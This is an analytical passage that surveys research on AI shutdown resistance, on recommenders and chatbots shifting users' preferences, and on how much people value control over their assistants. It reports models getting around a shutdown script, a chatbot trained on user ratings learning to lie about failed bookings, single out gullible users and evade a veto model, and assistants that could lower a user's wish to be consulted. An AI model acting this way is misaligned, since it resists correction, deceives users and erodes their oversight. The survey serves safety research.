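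Obedience is the easiest of Carey and Everitt's conditions to test. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script in 88–95% of runs. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. All of these models are now more than a year old. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any agent run into a shutdown test, but an agent can pass every such test and still make its user less inclined to stop it.

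Thorstad deliberately leaves manipulation and deception aside, and argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make systems perform worse. For *w*, the size of the tax depends on which preferences we use to calculate it. A path-specific assistant gives up 14 points over ten days with the ask-or-act user if we measure by real-time reward, but nothing if we measure by her original preferences. The user who checks everything compulsively and is miserable about it may lose more, because a path-specific assistant gains nothing by suggesting an exercise that could help her to let go, even though she would be glad of it afterwards.

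## Experiments with simulated users

The path-specific recommenders slowed the drift in their users' tastes, but those users were simulated with a few lines of code. Every simulation is limited because someone has to decide in advance how its users respond. A simulation can still show whether a learning system finds ways of influencing users that increase its reward, and whether a remedy stops it. It also gives researchers a complete record of what each user wanted at every step, which they can't get from real people.

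The main simulations are about tastes, opinions and advice. None gives its users a *w*, so we can learn from them about influence on preferences in general and about possible remedies, but not about whether an assistant would lower *w*.

### A penalty for shifting preferences

Two years before the DR-MDP paper, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to predict how a recommender would change people's tastes and to train one that changed them less (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, 2022).

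The simulation represents each user's taste and each item as a direction on a circle. An item is worth 1 to the user if it points the same way as their taste, 0 if it is at right angles and −1 if it points the opposite way. At each step, the recommender offers a mix of items and the user picks one. Users tend to pick items they value and items that make up more of the mix.

Users' tastes can then shift. Users expect later mixes to resemble the most common items in the current one, and they drift towards tastes that those mixes would satisfy. They still give more weight to the tastes they already have. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

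All users start with tastes near 130°. Users near 80°, and especially those near 270°, choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The researchers acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that manipulating users increases engagement, and that not every real setting will have this property.

A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement moved users to around 270°. One that considered only the current step did the same to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, most users would have drifted towards 80°.

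A real company can't see its users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also worked out how to estimate those tastes from past interactions. They used 10,000 simulated histories, each ten steps long, that recorded only what the recommender offered and what the user picked.

1. A neural network reads a user's history and guesses their current taste. Nobody tells it the true taste. A fixed rule about how people choose turns the guess into a prediction of the next pick, and training corrects the network when the prediction is wrong.
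2. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it offer a mix to the simulated user, have the network predict the pick, add both to the history and repeat. They average over many such runs.
3. To estimate how a user would have developed under a different recommender from the start, a second network works backwards from later picks to the initial taste, and a third works forwards from there.

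The forecasts of tastes were almost as good as an exact calculation that used the true rules of the simulation. The backwards-and-forwards estimates were somewhat worse. The method still worked when the researchers gave it a slightly wrong rule about how people choose, but larger errors made the results worse.

The penalty compares the user's actual tastes with their initial tastes and with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. Natural-shift reward uses an inactive system for the same purpose. Carroll and colleagues would have preferred to use the tastes of someone who could see all the available content and freely decide what to look at, but nobody can collect data from such a person.

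Let *R* be total engagement as judged by the tastes the user has at each step. Let *R*₀ be the value of the same picks judged by the initial tastes, and *R*ᵣ their value judged by the tastes the user would have had under random recommendations. The penalised objective is

*R* − ν₁(*R* − *R*₀) − ν₂(*R* − *R*ᵣ),

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. The experiments gave the three scores equal weight, which amounts to setting both strengths to one third. The objective is then (*R* + *R*₀ + *R*ᵣ)/3. So the penalty works by letting three versions of the user judge the outcome and averaging their verdicts.

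The following results come from training each recommender directly on the simulated users and scoring it with their true tastes.

| Recommender | Engagement (*R*) | By initial tastes (*R*₀) | By tastes under random recommendations (*R*ᵣ) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
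| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but users got nothing of value from what they picked, judged by their initial tastes. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

A system trained on the combined score should do well on it, so the more useful finding is that the estimated users were good enough to train on. A penalised recommender trained only on the neural network's imitation of users scored 15.52 with the true ones. However, the imitation overestimated the scores of manipulative recommenders. The unpenalised recommender trained on it got a combined score of 7.17 with the imitated users but only 3.36 with the true ones. The estimated scores still ranked the recommenders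 correctly, so a company could have used them to choose between recommenders, but not to decide whether any of them was safe.

### Applying the penalty to *w*

To copy this method, a developer would first need a rule for estimating *w* from observable behavior, such as how often a user turns approvals off or objects to an action the assistant took without approval. If the rule didn't account for trust and fatigue, the developer would mistake changes in either for changes in *w*.

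The developer would also need histories from assistants that behave in different ways. If every past assistant acted without asking and offered no alternative, the records would contain few choices that the developer could use to infer how much people wanted to be asked.

It isn't clear what should replace random recommendations either. The nearest equivalent is an assistant that flips a coin each day to decide whether to ask. If a user's *w* starts at 5 and falls by half a point each time the assistant acts without asking her, ten days of coin-flipping would lower it to about 2.5, so the baseline itself would favour acting alone.

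If the developer solves all these problems and both baselines have *w* = 5, the penalty stops the assistant from lecturing the ask-or-act user into minding less. Asking every day for ten days scores 70 under her current preferences and 70 under each baseline, for a total of 210. Lecturing her and then acting alone scores 84 under her current preferences and 44 under each baseline, for a total of 172. These totals give her current preferences a weight of 1 and the two baselines a combined weight of 2, as in the experiments. If the baselines' combined weight were less than about 0.54, lecturing would score higher.

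The penalty works less well if *w* is a pleasure she takes in being asked (*b* = 1). Asking her every day scores 120 by each judge, or 360 in total. If the assistant first raises her *w* from 5 to 9, with the same one-off loss of 6, asking her every day scores 154 by her current preferences and 114 by each baseline, or 382 in total. So the penalised assistant would still make her keener to be consulted. The penalty measures whether the assistant's behaviour suits her old preferences, so it can fail to prevent a change in the preferences themselves if the behaviour stays the same.

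A limit on the change itself, like those in *Constructive Alignment*, would catch this. The paper suggests comparing how people would act in the same fixed situation when nobody can observe their preferences. To apply this to *w*, a developer could give users of two assistants the same choice between being asked and letting the assistant go ahead. A difference in their answers could still come from trust rather than from *w*.

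### A small nudge, repeated

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that a system that faithfully tries to carry out people's intentions will end up narrowing them. They use "agency" to mean having many worthwhile goals to choose from and being able to achieve them. This is broader than control over an assistant, though losing one could easily lead to losing the other.

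In simulations of 10,000 steps, a person repeatedly chose among four equally good options. In the simplest simulation, the options gave a reward of 1 for certain, 4 with a probability of 25%, 10 with a probability of 10% and 100 with a probability of 1%, so each was worth 1 on average. The person picked at random while an AI system watched and kept a running estimate of each option's value. Although the person was indifferent, the system ranked the four options first 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, respectively, because its estimates for the riskier options varied more.

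In the next simulation, there was no AI system, and the value of each option to the person drifted at random. The person kept choosing all four options about equally often.

Mitelut and colleagues then added an adviser. At each step, it identified the option the person seemed to value most, recommended it and nudged its value upwards. The nudge was only 1/200 the size of the random drift, but eventually nearly all the person's reward came from one option. The person also got more total reward than without the adviser, so the process would have counted as a success under an objective like real-time reward.

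Such a small nudge can matter because random steps mostly cancel out, while nudges in the same direction add up. After 10,000 random steps with a typical size of 1, a value will be about 100 away from where it started. Over the same number of steps, nudges of 1/200 in one direction add up to 50, which is a comparable distance. An option that gets ahead also receives more nudges, which push it further ahead.

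Showing the adviser just the person's initial values helped only partly. A hard limit on how far the adviser could change the value of any option preserved the person's range of choices, but Mitelut and colleagues rightly call this result trivial.

The paper concludes that systems of this kind "converge on strategies" that remove people's options, but the simulation doesn't show this. The researchers wrote the nudge into the program, and the adviser would have applied it whether or not it led to more reward, so the result is evidence of drift rather than of a learned incentive.

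It does show that a weak influence can overcome much stronger ones if it always pushes in the same direction. That could apply to *w*. News stories and friends' opinions might push a person's *w* up one month and down the next, while an assistant that skips a question whenever it can might push it down slightly every day.

The simulation assumes that nothing pulls values back to where they began, and its results depend heavily on this. If 1% of any change faded at each step, a constant nudge of 1/200 would never shift a value by more than 0.5, while the random steps would still move it by about 7.

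### A separate score for agency

Mitelut and colleagues think a system should score the preservation of agency separately from how well it satisfies people. For each goal *g* that a person could pursue, *f*(*g*) measures both what the goal would contribute to the person's well-being and how able they are to achieve it. The agency score of an action is the sum of these values as they would be after the action, except that if a value has fallen, it is multiplied by a factor ζ before being added. The system picks the action with the highest sum of expected human approval and agency score. In the full version, the agency score covers everyone the action affects.

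The factor ζ is meant to stop a large gain in one goal from outweighing the loss of another. For example, if a person has two goals worth 5 each and an action raises one to 9 but cuts the other to 2, a plain sum would favor the action because the total rises from 10 to 11. With ζ = 0.25, the score is 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 9.5, which is below 10, so the agency score counts against the action.

Mitelut and colleagues hope for a version of the formula in which no economic gain could make up for a loss of agency, but this one doesn't achieve that. If ζ is between 0 and 1, a big enough gain can always make up for the loss. If ζ is negative, say −10, then cutting the second goal to 2 scores 9 − 20 = −11, but destroying it completely scores 9 + 0 = 9, so a system maximizing the score would destroy the goal rather than damage it. Multiplying the size of the loss by a penalty, instead of multiplying what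 is left, would avoid this. They didn't test the formula, because their simulation used the hard limit.

The underlying idea is still attractive for *w*, because if an assistant's objective includes a score for the user's control that doesn't depend on how much she currently wants it, lowering her *w* doesn't make that score easier to earn. Suppose the assistant gets a bonus for each day that it asks, and *w* is purely a dislike of being bypassed. After the lecture, acting alone is worth 9 a day. A bonus of 2 makes asking worth 9 as well, so the assistant never gains from giving the lecture.

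However, a more persuasive assistant might lower her *w* to 0, which would make acting alone worth 10. The bonus would have to be 3 to rule this out. But the woman who never wants to hear about another insurance claim already had a *w* of 0, so asking her about claims would be worth 7 + 3 = 10, the same as acting alone. A bonus large enough to protect everyone from complete persuasion therefore also removes the assistant's reason to respect a sincere wish to delegate.

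### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Neither of these simulations used a language model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained one and examined what it learned. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chatbot from 2024 that already had ordinary safety training.

The model talked to simulated users, and another language model decided whether each user would give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training made replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely. Then the new version of the model talked to more users, and so on for several rounds. There were four kinds of conversation:

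- A user in a therapy-like chat describes a temptation, such as drug use, and likes replies that support giving in to it.
- A user asks the chatbot to book something, but the booking tool fails in a way that the user can't see.
- A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, acts on the conversation and then rates it.
- A user asks about politics and likes agreement.

When all users rewarded bad behaviour in these ways, the model learned to manipulate and deceive them within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, left out the risks of harmful actions and agreed with extreme political views. It also told users that failed bookings had gone through. Experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, gave similar results.

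One of the model's booking tactics comes close to making a person easier to satisfy. After failing to book a trip, the model sometimes tried to talk the user out of going, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who no longer wants the trip has no reason to complain that it wasn't booked, just as a user who no longer wants to be asked has no reason to complain that the assistant didn't ask. But the model learned this tactic to hide a failure, and it tried to change the user's wish for the trip, not their wish for control.

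Williams and colleagues then made most users in the therapy-like chats respond sensibly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The clues came from background descriptions of the users. The researchers had asked a language model to write descriptions implying that susceptible users were "gullible/overdependent" on the chatbot and easily convinced by it, and that other users were independent and able to make their own decisions. The results held even when gullibility wasn't mentioned.

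This is the part of the study nearest to *w*, because someone who depends on a chatbot for decisions may well place little value on making them. However, the user descriptions combine this dependence with being easy to fool, and they never change. The model learned to recognise people who were already dependent but didn't learn to make them so. Making users dependent would improve its ratings only if they then rated it more highly, and conversations of one or two exchanges give it little chance to learn whether they would. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable for the model to learn more harmful behaviour from them.

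The remedies had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could lead a developer to think the problem was gone.

Using a second model to veto harmful conversations before training often helped more. The researchers tried giving the second model a simple instruction to look for harm, a list of principles or a five-point scale, and they also tried using vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. None of these was clearly best. In the booking conversations, a veto stopped the trained model from lying about failures, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead, which the second model was worse at spotting. An assistant that lowered *w* with mild, truthful remarks would probably be at least as hard to catch.

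Ordinary tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. The researchers also had the models write out their reasoning before replying. This reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and often showed a willingness to manipulate people for their own good, so a developer checking it for plans to exploit users would mostly have found good intentions.

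### Later tests of the same effect

These models are now old and small, and later studies suggest that the results depend on details of the set-up. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of the four kinds of conversation and trained eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible.

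In the therapy-like chats, larger models exploited susceptible users less. The rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model exploited users less than every smaller one. In the other two settings, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 for advice and +0.72 for politics. Eshuijs and colleagues attributed the difference to the settings. In the therapy-like chats, the model acts as a therapist and gets an explicit description of the user's weaknesses. In the other two, it is a general assistant and has to infer from the way people write what they would like to hear. Assistants that people use for errands are more like the general assistant, so larger ones may exploit susceptible users more. However, all eleven models date from 2023 and 2024, and the trend may not hold for current ones.

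The training method also mattered. Williams and colleagues collected 160 conversations per round, each from a different starting point, and trained on the ten best and ten worst. A harmful reply that the model hardly ever gives can get into training this way if it earns a high rating. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so training mostly strengthened habits the model already had, and its earlier safety training gave it some protection.

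Most safety tests again failed to predict which models would go wrong. Tests for flattery did predict this, but only where exploiting people depended on guessing what they wanted.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found similar effects when they trained two models with 8 billion parameters to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons. Some of the percentage increases are large because the starting rates were low. For one model, disinformation in social media posts rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, while for the other it fell.

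El and Zou also checked one result with real people. Participants compared product descriptions from a trained model and its untrained version, and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56%). So what a model learns from simulated customers can work on real ones, at least a little. The test covered only appeal in a single setting, and it doesn't show that the descriptions changed what anyone wanted.

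Companies can also train on ratings from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward based on people's "Love" reactions to Meta's chatbot. The researchers combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The "Love" reward sometimes penalised the chatbot for refusing requests that it should refuse, because people rarely give refusals a "Love" reaction. They may also rarely give one when a chatbot asks for permission.

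*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes newer remedies, including rewards aimed specifically at deception and signals from models that monitor themselves. The rewards would help with false claims about failed bookings, but they would not catch a lecture that lowers *w* and contains no lies.

### When trust keeps people using an assistant

All of these studies look at influence in short conversations or on isolated people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everybody has a personal assistant and the world keeps changing. The model consists of equations and doesn't involve a language model. A typical simulation has 1,000 users and runs for 10,000 steps.

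A user's values *V* are a list of numbers. The assistant keeps its own estimate of them, *M*. A third list, *E*, contains the values that would serve the user best in current conditions. Leaving out random variation and the influence of friends, two things happen at each step:

- The user's values change by α(*M* − *V*) + ℓ(*E* − *V*). The first part is the assistant's pull towards its picture of the user, and the second is what the user learns from experience.
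- The assistant's estimate changes by λ(*V* − *M*), as it catches up with the user.

The assistant learns from the past, so it pulls people towards what they used to value. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures how strongly the assistant influences its user.

People are more likely to use the assistant when they trust it, and they trust it more when its picture of them is accurate. The probability of use is exp(−γ|*V* − *M*|²), where a higher γ means that a mismatch puts users off more easily. The formula does not include *E*, so if the user and the assistant both fail to keep up with changes in the world, the user sees no reason to stop. The paper calls this a "trust trap".

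When conditions change at a steady speed *v*, the user eventually lags behind them by *v*(α + λ)/(λℓ), while the gap between user and assistant settles at *v*/λ, whatever α is. With the paper's standard settings (α = λ = 0.1, ℓ = 0.05, γ = 5 and *v* = 0.002), the user lags by 0.08, twice as much as without the assistant's pull. Raising α to 0.5 triples the lag to 0.24. The assistant looks just as trustworthy, because in both cases the gap between user and assistant is only 0.02 and the probability of use is 99.8%.

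Tomašev and colleagues represent flattery with a number between 0 and 1 for how well the assistant hides the mismatch between its picture of a user and the actual user. As this number approaches 1, people keep using the assistant almost regardless of how large the mismatch is.

The researchers describe a loop in which trust leads to use, use gives the assistant influence, and influence keeps the user close to the assistant's picture, which maintains trust. The simulations contain only part of this loop because they hold the strength of the influence constant, although in the most general version of the equations it depends on how much people use the assistant. The results therefore show that a close match between user and picture keeps people using the assistant and that the assistant's influence slows them down, but not that heavier use leads to stronger influence.

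Users can also counteract a recommender's influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a user with a fixed "innate" opinion and a recommender that keeps showing them the opposite view. A user who always clicks ends up somewhere between the two, while one who gradually uses the system less drifts back to the innate opinion. This is encouraging, but the second user needs a reason to cut down, and a user in a trust trap doesn't notice one.

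If *w* were one of the values in the model of Tomašev and colleagues, the assistant would keep it where it used to be, which can be just as bad for control as lowering it. Suppose a user's *w* is 1, but agents have become riskier and her experience now supports a *w* of 5. She is better off being asked once her *w* passes 3. With the standard learning rates, that would take 14 steps without influence from the assistant, 25 with α = 0.1, and 80 with α = 0.5.

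Two extensions of the model make things worse for the simulated user. In one, she learns about the world partly through the assistant, so its picture of her affects what she sees. If half of what she learns comes through the assistant, she lags behind steadily changing conditions by 0.18 instead of 0.08 with the standard settings. This seems a realistic worry for *w*, because people often rely on an assistant's own reports to find out what it did.

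The other extension could lower *w*. Developers train assistants on their own values as well as on what users want, and in the model this pulls every assistant's estimate of what its user values towards the same point. Suppose the developer's values imply a *w* of 1, while the user's experience supports 5. If the assistant moves towards the developer's values as fast as it learns from the user, and the other settings are standard, the user's *w* settles at 3. Every other user's *w* also moves towards 1. This can happen without any assistant having an incentive to change anyone, as long as the developer finds permission prompts fussy. A developer who valued the prompts highly would push *w* up in the same way.

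Tomašev and colleagues suggest that assistants should reduce their influence when a user is falling behind, and update their picture of the user faster. This works well in the model because the equations include the right values and the user's distance from them. A real assistant would have to know what a user's *w* ought to be before it could tell that she was behind. The researchers acknowledge that they treat every change in the world as one that people should adapt to, and that holding on to old values may sometimes protect people from harmful changes. The model would count a user as maladapted if she kept a high *w* while everyone around her stopped caring about control, even though she might be the only one still checking.

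## Experiments with people

A simulated user cares about whatever the programmer decides. To find out whether real people value control for its own sake, researchers have to test what people will give up to keep it. Economists have done this, with fairly consistent results. We know much less about how far an AI system could change the value people place on control, because most experiments on AI influence have been about politics.

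### Putting a price on control

People may refuse to hand over a decision because they doubt that anyone else would make it well, or because they want to make it themselves. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated these motives with a two-player game. One player, the principal, starts with the right to make a decision and can pass that right to the other, the agent.

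Whoever ends up with the right to decide chooses between two versions of a project and sets an effort level from 0 to 100, which equals the percentage chance that the project succeeds. In one of the game's ten variants, an effort of *E* costs *E*²/100 points. The principal gets 100 points if the project fails. If it succeeds, she gets 220 with the version she prefers or 190 with the version the agent prefers.

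The measurement has four steps:

1. The agent privately commits to an effort level. Without seeing it, the principal names the lowest effort at which she would let the agent decide. If the agent's effort is at least that high, the right passes to the agent, and otherwise she keeps it.
2. She also chooses what to do if she keeps the right. Her choices now define two gambles. The "control lottery" is the gamble she faces if she decides. The "delegation lottery" is the one she faces if the agent only just meets her minimum and picks the version that suits the agent.
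3. In a separate task, she names the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of each gamble. Both gambles appear in a set of 20, in random order, and nobody tells her that they came from her own choices.
4. The control premium is the value she puts on the delegation lottery minus the value she puts on the control lottery.

At her chosen minimum, the principal should be indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up. If the delegation lottery is still worth more to her as a plain gamble, keeping the decision must have been worth the difference.

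Suppose a principal cares only about her average winnings. If she decides herself, her best effort is 60, which earns her 0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136 points. An agent whose effort is 40 would also earn her 136 (0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100), so she should set her minimum at 40. If she insists on 60 instead, she turns down agents who would have earned her more than she can earn herself. The delegation lottery is then worth 154 points, and her control premium is the difference of 18 points, or about 13%.

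Real people also dislike risk and care about what the other player gets. Valuing both gambles outside the game accounts for this, since the same attitudes affect both values. Her guess about the agent's effort doesn't matter either, because her minimum applies to the effort the agent actually chose. The method therefore holds constant both the results and her beliefs about them, which any measurement of *w* must do.

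On average, the 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries. This premium varied a lot between principals, with a standard deviation of 15.6 percentage points, but it was positive for 83% of them and negative for only 16%. The average was positive in all ten variants. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) suggested in *Econometrica* that the premium might help explain why managers like power and why some people choose to be self-employed.

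The size of the premium is less certain than its existence. If we compare the lotteries' average winnings instead of the values people put on them, the difference is only 7.1%. The method also relies on people finding their point of indifference in a fairly complicated game. Bartling and colleagues showed principals both gambles and let them revise their choices, and the minimums varied between games roughly as they should have. The premium didn't seem to come from a general dislike of losses or from an illusion that taking part improves one's luck. When principals could pay to roll the dice themselves, 91% wouldn't pay anything.

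Doubling all payoffs roughly doubled the premium, so a person's *w* probably depends on what is at stake. For a job worth 10, a 16.7% premium would be about 1.7. A user with that *w* would want an assistant to ask her when asking lowers the job's value by 1, but not when it lowers it by 3, as in the ask-or-act example. The assistant in that example would already act alone with such a user, so even a slight fall in her *w* could raise its score.

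The premium was also higher when the principal and the agent wanted the same version of the project than when their interests differed sharply. This is a problem for Russell's example of Harriet, who stops caring whether her robot defers to her once it is sure to do what she wants, because many people might still want to make the decision themselves.

### What the premium leaves open

Bartling and colleagues point out that the premium combines what a person gains by deciding and what they lose by being subject to somebody else's decision. Their experiment measures only the sum, so it can't measure *b*, the share of *w* that is pleasure at being asked.

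Adding a random draw that nobody controls might separate the two parts of *w*. Suppose a user could keep a decision, give it to her assistant or leave it to the draw. If she would pay a lot to replace the assistant with the draw, but little to replace the draw with her own decision, most of her *w* is annoyance at being bypassed. This works only if what the draw means to her doesn't depend on her *w*, which would need testing.

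Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, studied why people pay the premium. They repeated the experiment in France and Japan with three kinds of agent and analysed the choices of 274 principals. The premiums below, in points, come from their estimates.

| Who decides if the principal doesn't | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41 | 19 |
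| A computer program, with nobody else affected | 37 | 41 |
| A computer program acting for another person | 42 | 31 |

If people wanted power over others, the premium should be higher when the program acts for a person than when nobody else is affected. If they wanted independence from other people, it should be higher still when that person decides. Neither difference was statistically significant in France, and in Japan both went the other way, though the evidence was weak. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the motive is "self-reliance", the desire to carry out one's own decision. They note that an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel, with a different design, did find a desire for independence.

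The most useful result for AI assistants is that people pay to keep decisions from a machine. In Japan, they paid about twice as much to keep decisions from a machine as from a person. But the machine was very crude, always choosing the project version that suited its own side and setting its effort at random, so the difference might not be the same for an assistant that had learned what its user wants.

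If self-reliance is the motive, permission prompts may be a poor way to satisfy it. A user who approves an assistant's plan is carrying out the assistant's decision, even though she could have stopped it. Setting the rules herself or doing some jobs without the assistant might satisfy her more.

### How much control people feel they have

Studies of robots give some support to this idea, although they measure how much control people feel they have rather than *w*. A person can notice that she has less control without minding, or care a lot about a small loss.

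Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four household robots to 21 people and asked how much control they would feel over each. With a statistical model, they estimated ratings on a five-point scale of 3.4 for a robot that the user steers by remote control, 2.5 for one that acts by itself after the user has taught it what to do, 1.5 for a fully autonomous robot with the manufacturer's program, and about 1.4 for one steered by an outside professional. So participants expected to feel more in control of a robot that acted alone on their instructions than of one that a stranger was steering.

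The participants also ranked the robots for particular tasks. They mostly preferred robots that acted alone for watering plants and fetching the mail, but wanted to steer the robot themselves for fetching medicine or making a snack for a child with allergies. Much of this difference probably reflects concern about the result rather than a desire for control for its own sake, since a mistake with an allergy could be disastrous. The rankings are stated preferences, as nobody in the study used a robot. Most participants were young women at an American university.

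People did use a machine in the experiment by Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*. Its 24 participants steered a robot arm towards objects with a joystick, while the arm's software blended their commands with its own. If *α* is the software's share, the direction of movement was

*α* × (software's command) + (1 − *α*) × (person's command).

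As *α* rose, the arm took shorter paths but people felt less in control of it. Across the trials, path length and the feeling of control had a correlation of 0.52.

The participants then set *α* themselves with a dial that started at one half. In about 54% of trials the average setting was at or near one half, and in two-thirds of trials nobody touched the dial during the task. The researchers acknowledge that the starting position may have influenced people. About a fifth of trials were near full automation and 5% had no automation, so some people accepted a weaker feeling of control when they could have had a stronger one. If a company treated its users' approval settings as evidence of how much they value control, those settings could easily reflect the company's default instead.

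*Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) comes closer to measuring how much people value control. In its second experiment, 116 people played a cooking game with AI partners and earned a bonus for each dish they delivered. They could tell one partner which jobs to do more or less of. They could see another partner's settings but not change them, and the third's were hidden. After three rounds with each partner, they chose one for a final round.

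Most participants chose the partner they could control. After adjusting for the number of dishes, participants also rated it more effective and enjoyable than the partner whose settings they could see but not change. The difference in ratings was about what 1.3 to 1.5 extra dishes would have produced. When participants had chosen the settings, their ratings depended more on whether the partner followed them.

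These results combine people's ratings with a real choice, but they don't measure a control premium. Nobody had to accept a lower payment to get the controllable partner, and people may have expected control to help them deliver more dishes in the final round. On some kitchen layouts, though, participants chose settings that delivered no more dishes than the alternatives, or fewer, which hints at another motive. McDonald and Gonzalez think these participants wanted a predictable partner. The participants may also not have known which settings worked best.

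### What people say they would delegate

Most of the evidence on everyday AI agents is about stated preferences. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Of the answers, 15% were "the entire amount" and 16% were "none". On a scale from 0 to 4, people wanted the most automation for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and the least for mental health and emotional support (1.51).

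Respondents were told to assume that the system could do the whole task, which should remove some of their doubts about its competence. But trust in the AI agent still strongly predicted their answers. People who scored one point higher on a five-point trust scale wanted 0.47 points more automation. Much of what the survey measures is therefore instrumental. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. This may be the survey's closest measure of *w*, although someone can enjoy a task without minding who decides how to do it.

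When people described how they would like an AI to help, many wanted it to do most of the work and leave the final decision to them, which Wheeler and colleagues call "bounded autonomy". One participant wanted an assistant to find times for an appointment but get approval before booking. But only 8.8% of the usable descriptions explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say. Others may have taken this control for granted, particularly the two-thirds who described the AI as helping or working alongside them.

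People who had already used AI for a task wanted more automation of that task, by 0.16 points after adjustment for trust and other factors. Using AI may have lowered *w*, but it may also be that people who care less about control are quicker to try AI, or that experience had reassured users in ways that a single question about trust doesn't capture. We can't distinguish these explanations with a survey that people answer only once.

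### People who move towards their agents

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) followed 12 people in the UK as each helped build an AI agent to represent them in decisions about household energy. At the start, all of them wanted an agent that would advise them and act only with their explicit permission. Some could imagine giving it more independence once they trusted it.

Each participant corrected a written description of themselves, answered test questions and compared their answers with the agent's. If the two differed too much, Fell updated the description and ran the test again. Ten of the 12 ended up strongly agreeing that their agent represented their preferences well, and most said they would be comfortable using it to manage their energy at home.

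The agents looked worse in a separate survey with new questions. Their answers were more alike than the people's, and more decisive. One question was about slowing electric car charging when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against. Participants saw only their own agent, so they couldn't have noticed the pattern.

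Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" because helping to build the agent gave people more confidence in it than the tests justified. This is mainly the "misled" case, in which a user stops checking because she overestimates how reliable her assistant is, though her *w* could stay the same.

But some participants also changed their views after reading the agent's answers. One had opposed automated control of appliances, but then decided that their real objection was to control by a third party and that they would rather manage their energy use themselves with smart controls. They may well have just clarified what they had wanted all along, and they still wanted to be in charge. The study had only 12 participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how often such changes happen or whether an hour's conversation with another person would have had the same effect.

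### How far AI can persuade people

The best evidence that AI systems can change people's minds comes from much larger experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

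AI systems raised agreement by about 13 percentage points compared with a chat about something unrelated. Ordinary people raised it by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for them and could earn cash bonuses. Extra coaching brought the debaters to 9.7. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on both people's actions and their opinions.

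Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they can provide. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and replied almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system's replies to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

This matters for *w* because information mostly changes beliefs. An assistant with this skill could probably convince its user that it is reliable, whether or not it is, and she would then check it less. Facts may be less useful for persuading her not to mind being bypassed by an assistant she already considers reliable. But few people have thought much about how often they want an assistant to ask them, so their views on this may be easy to change.

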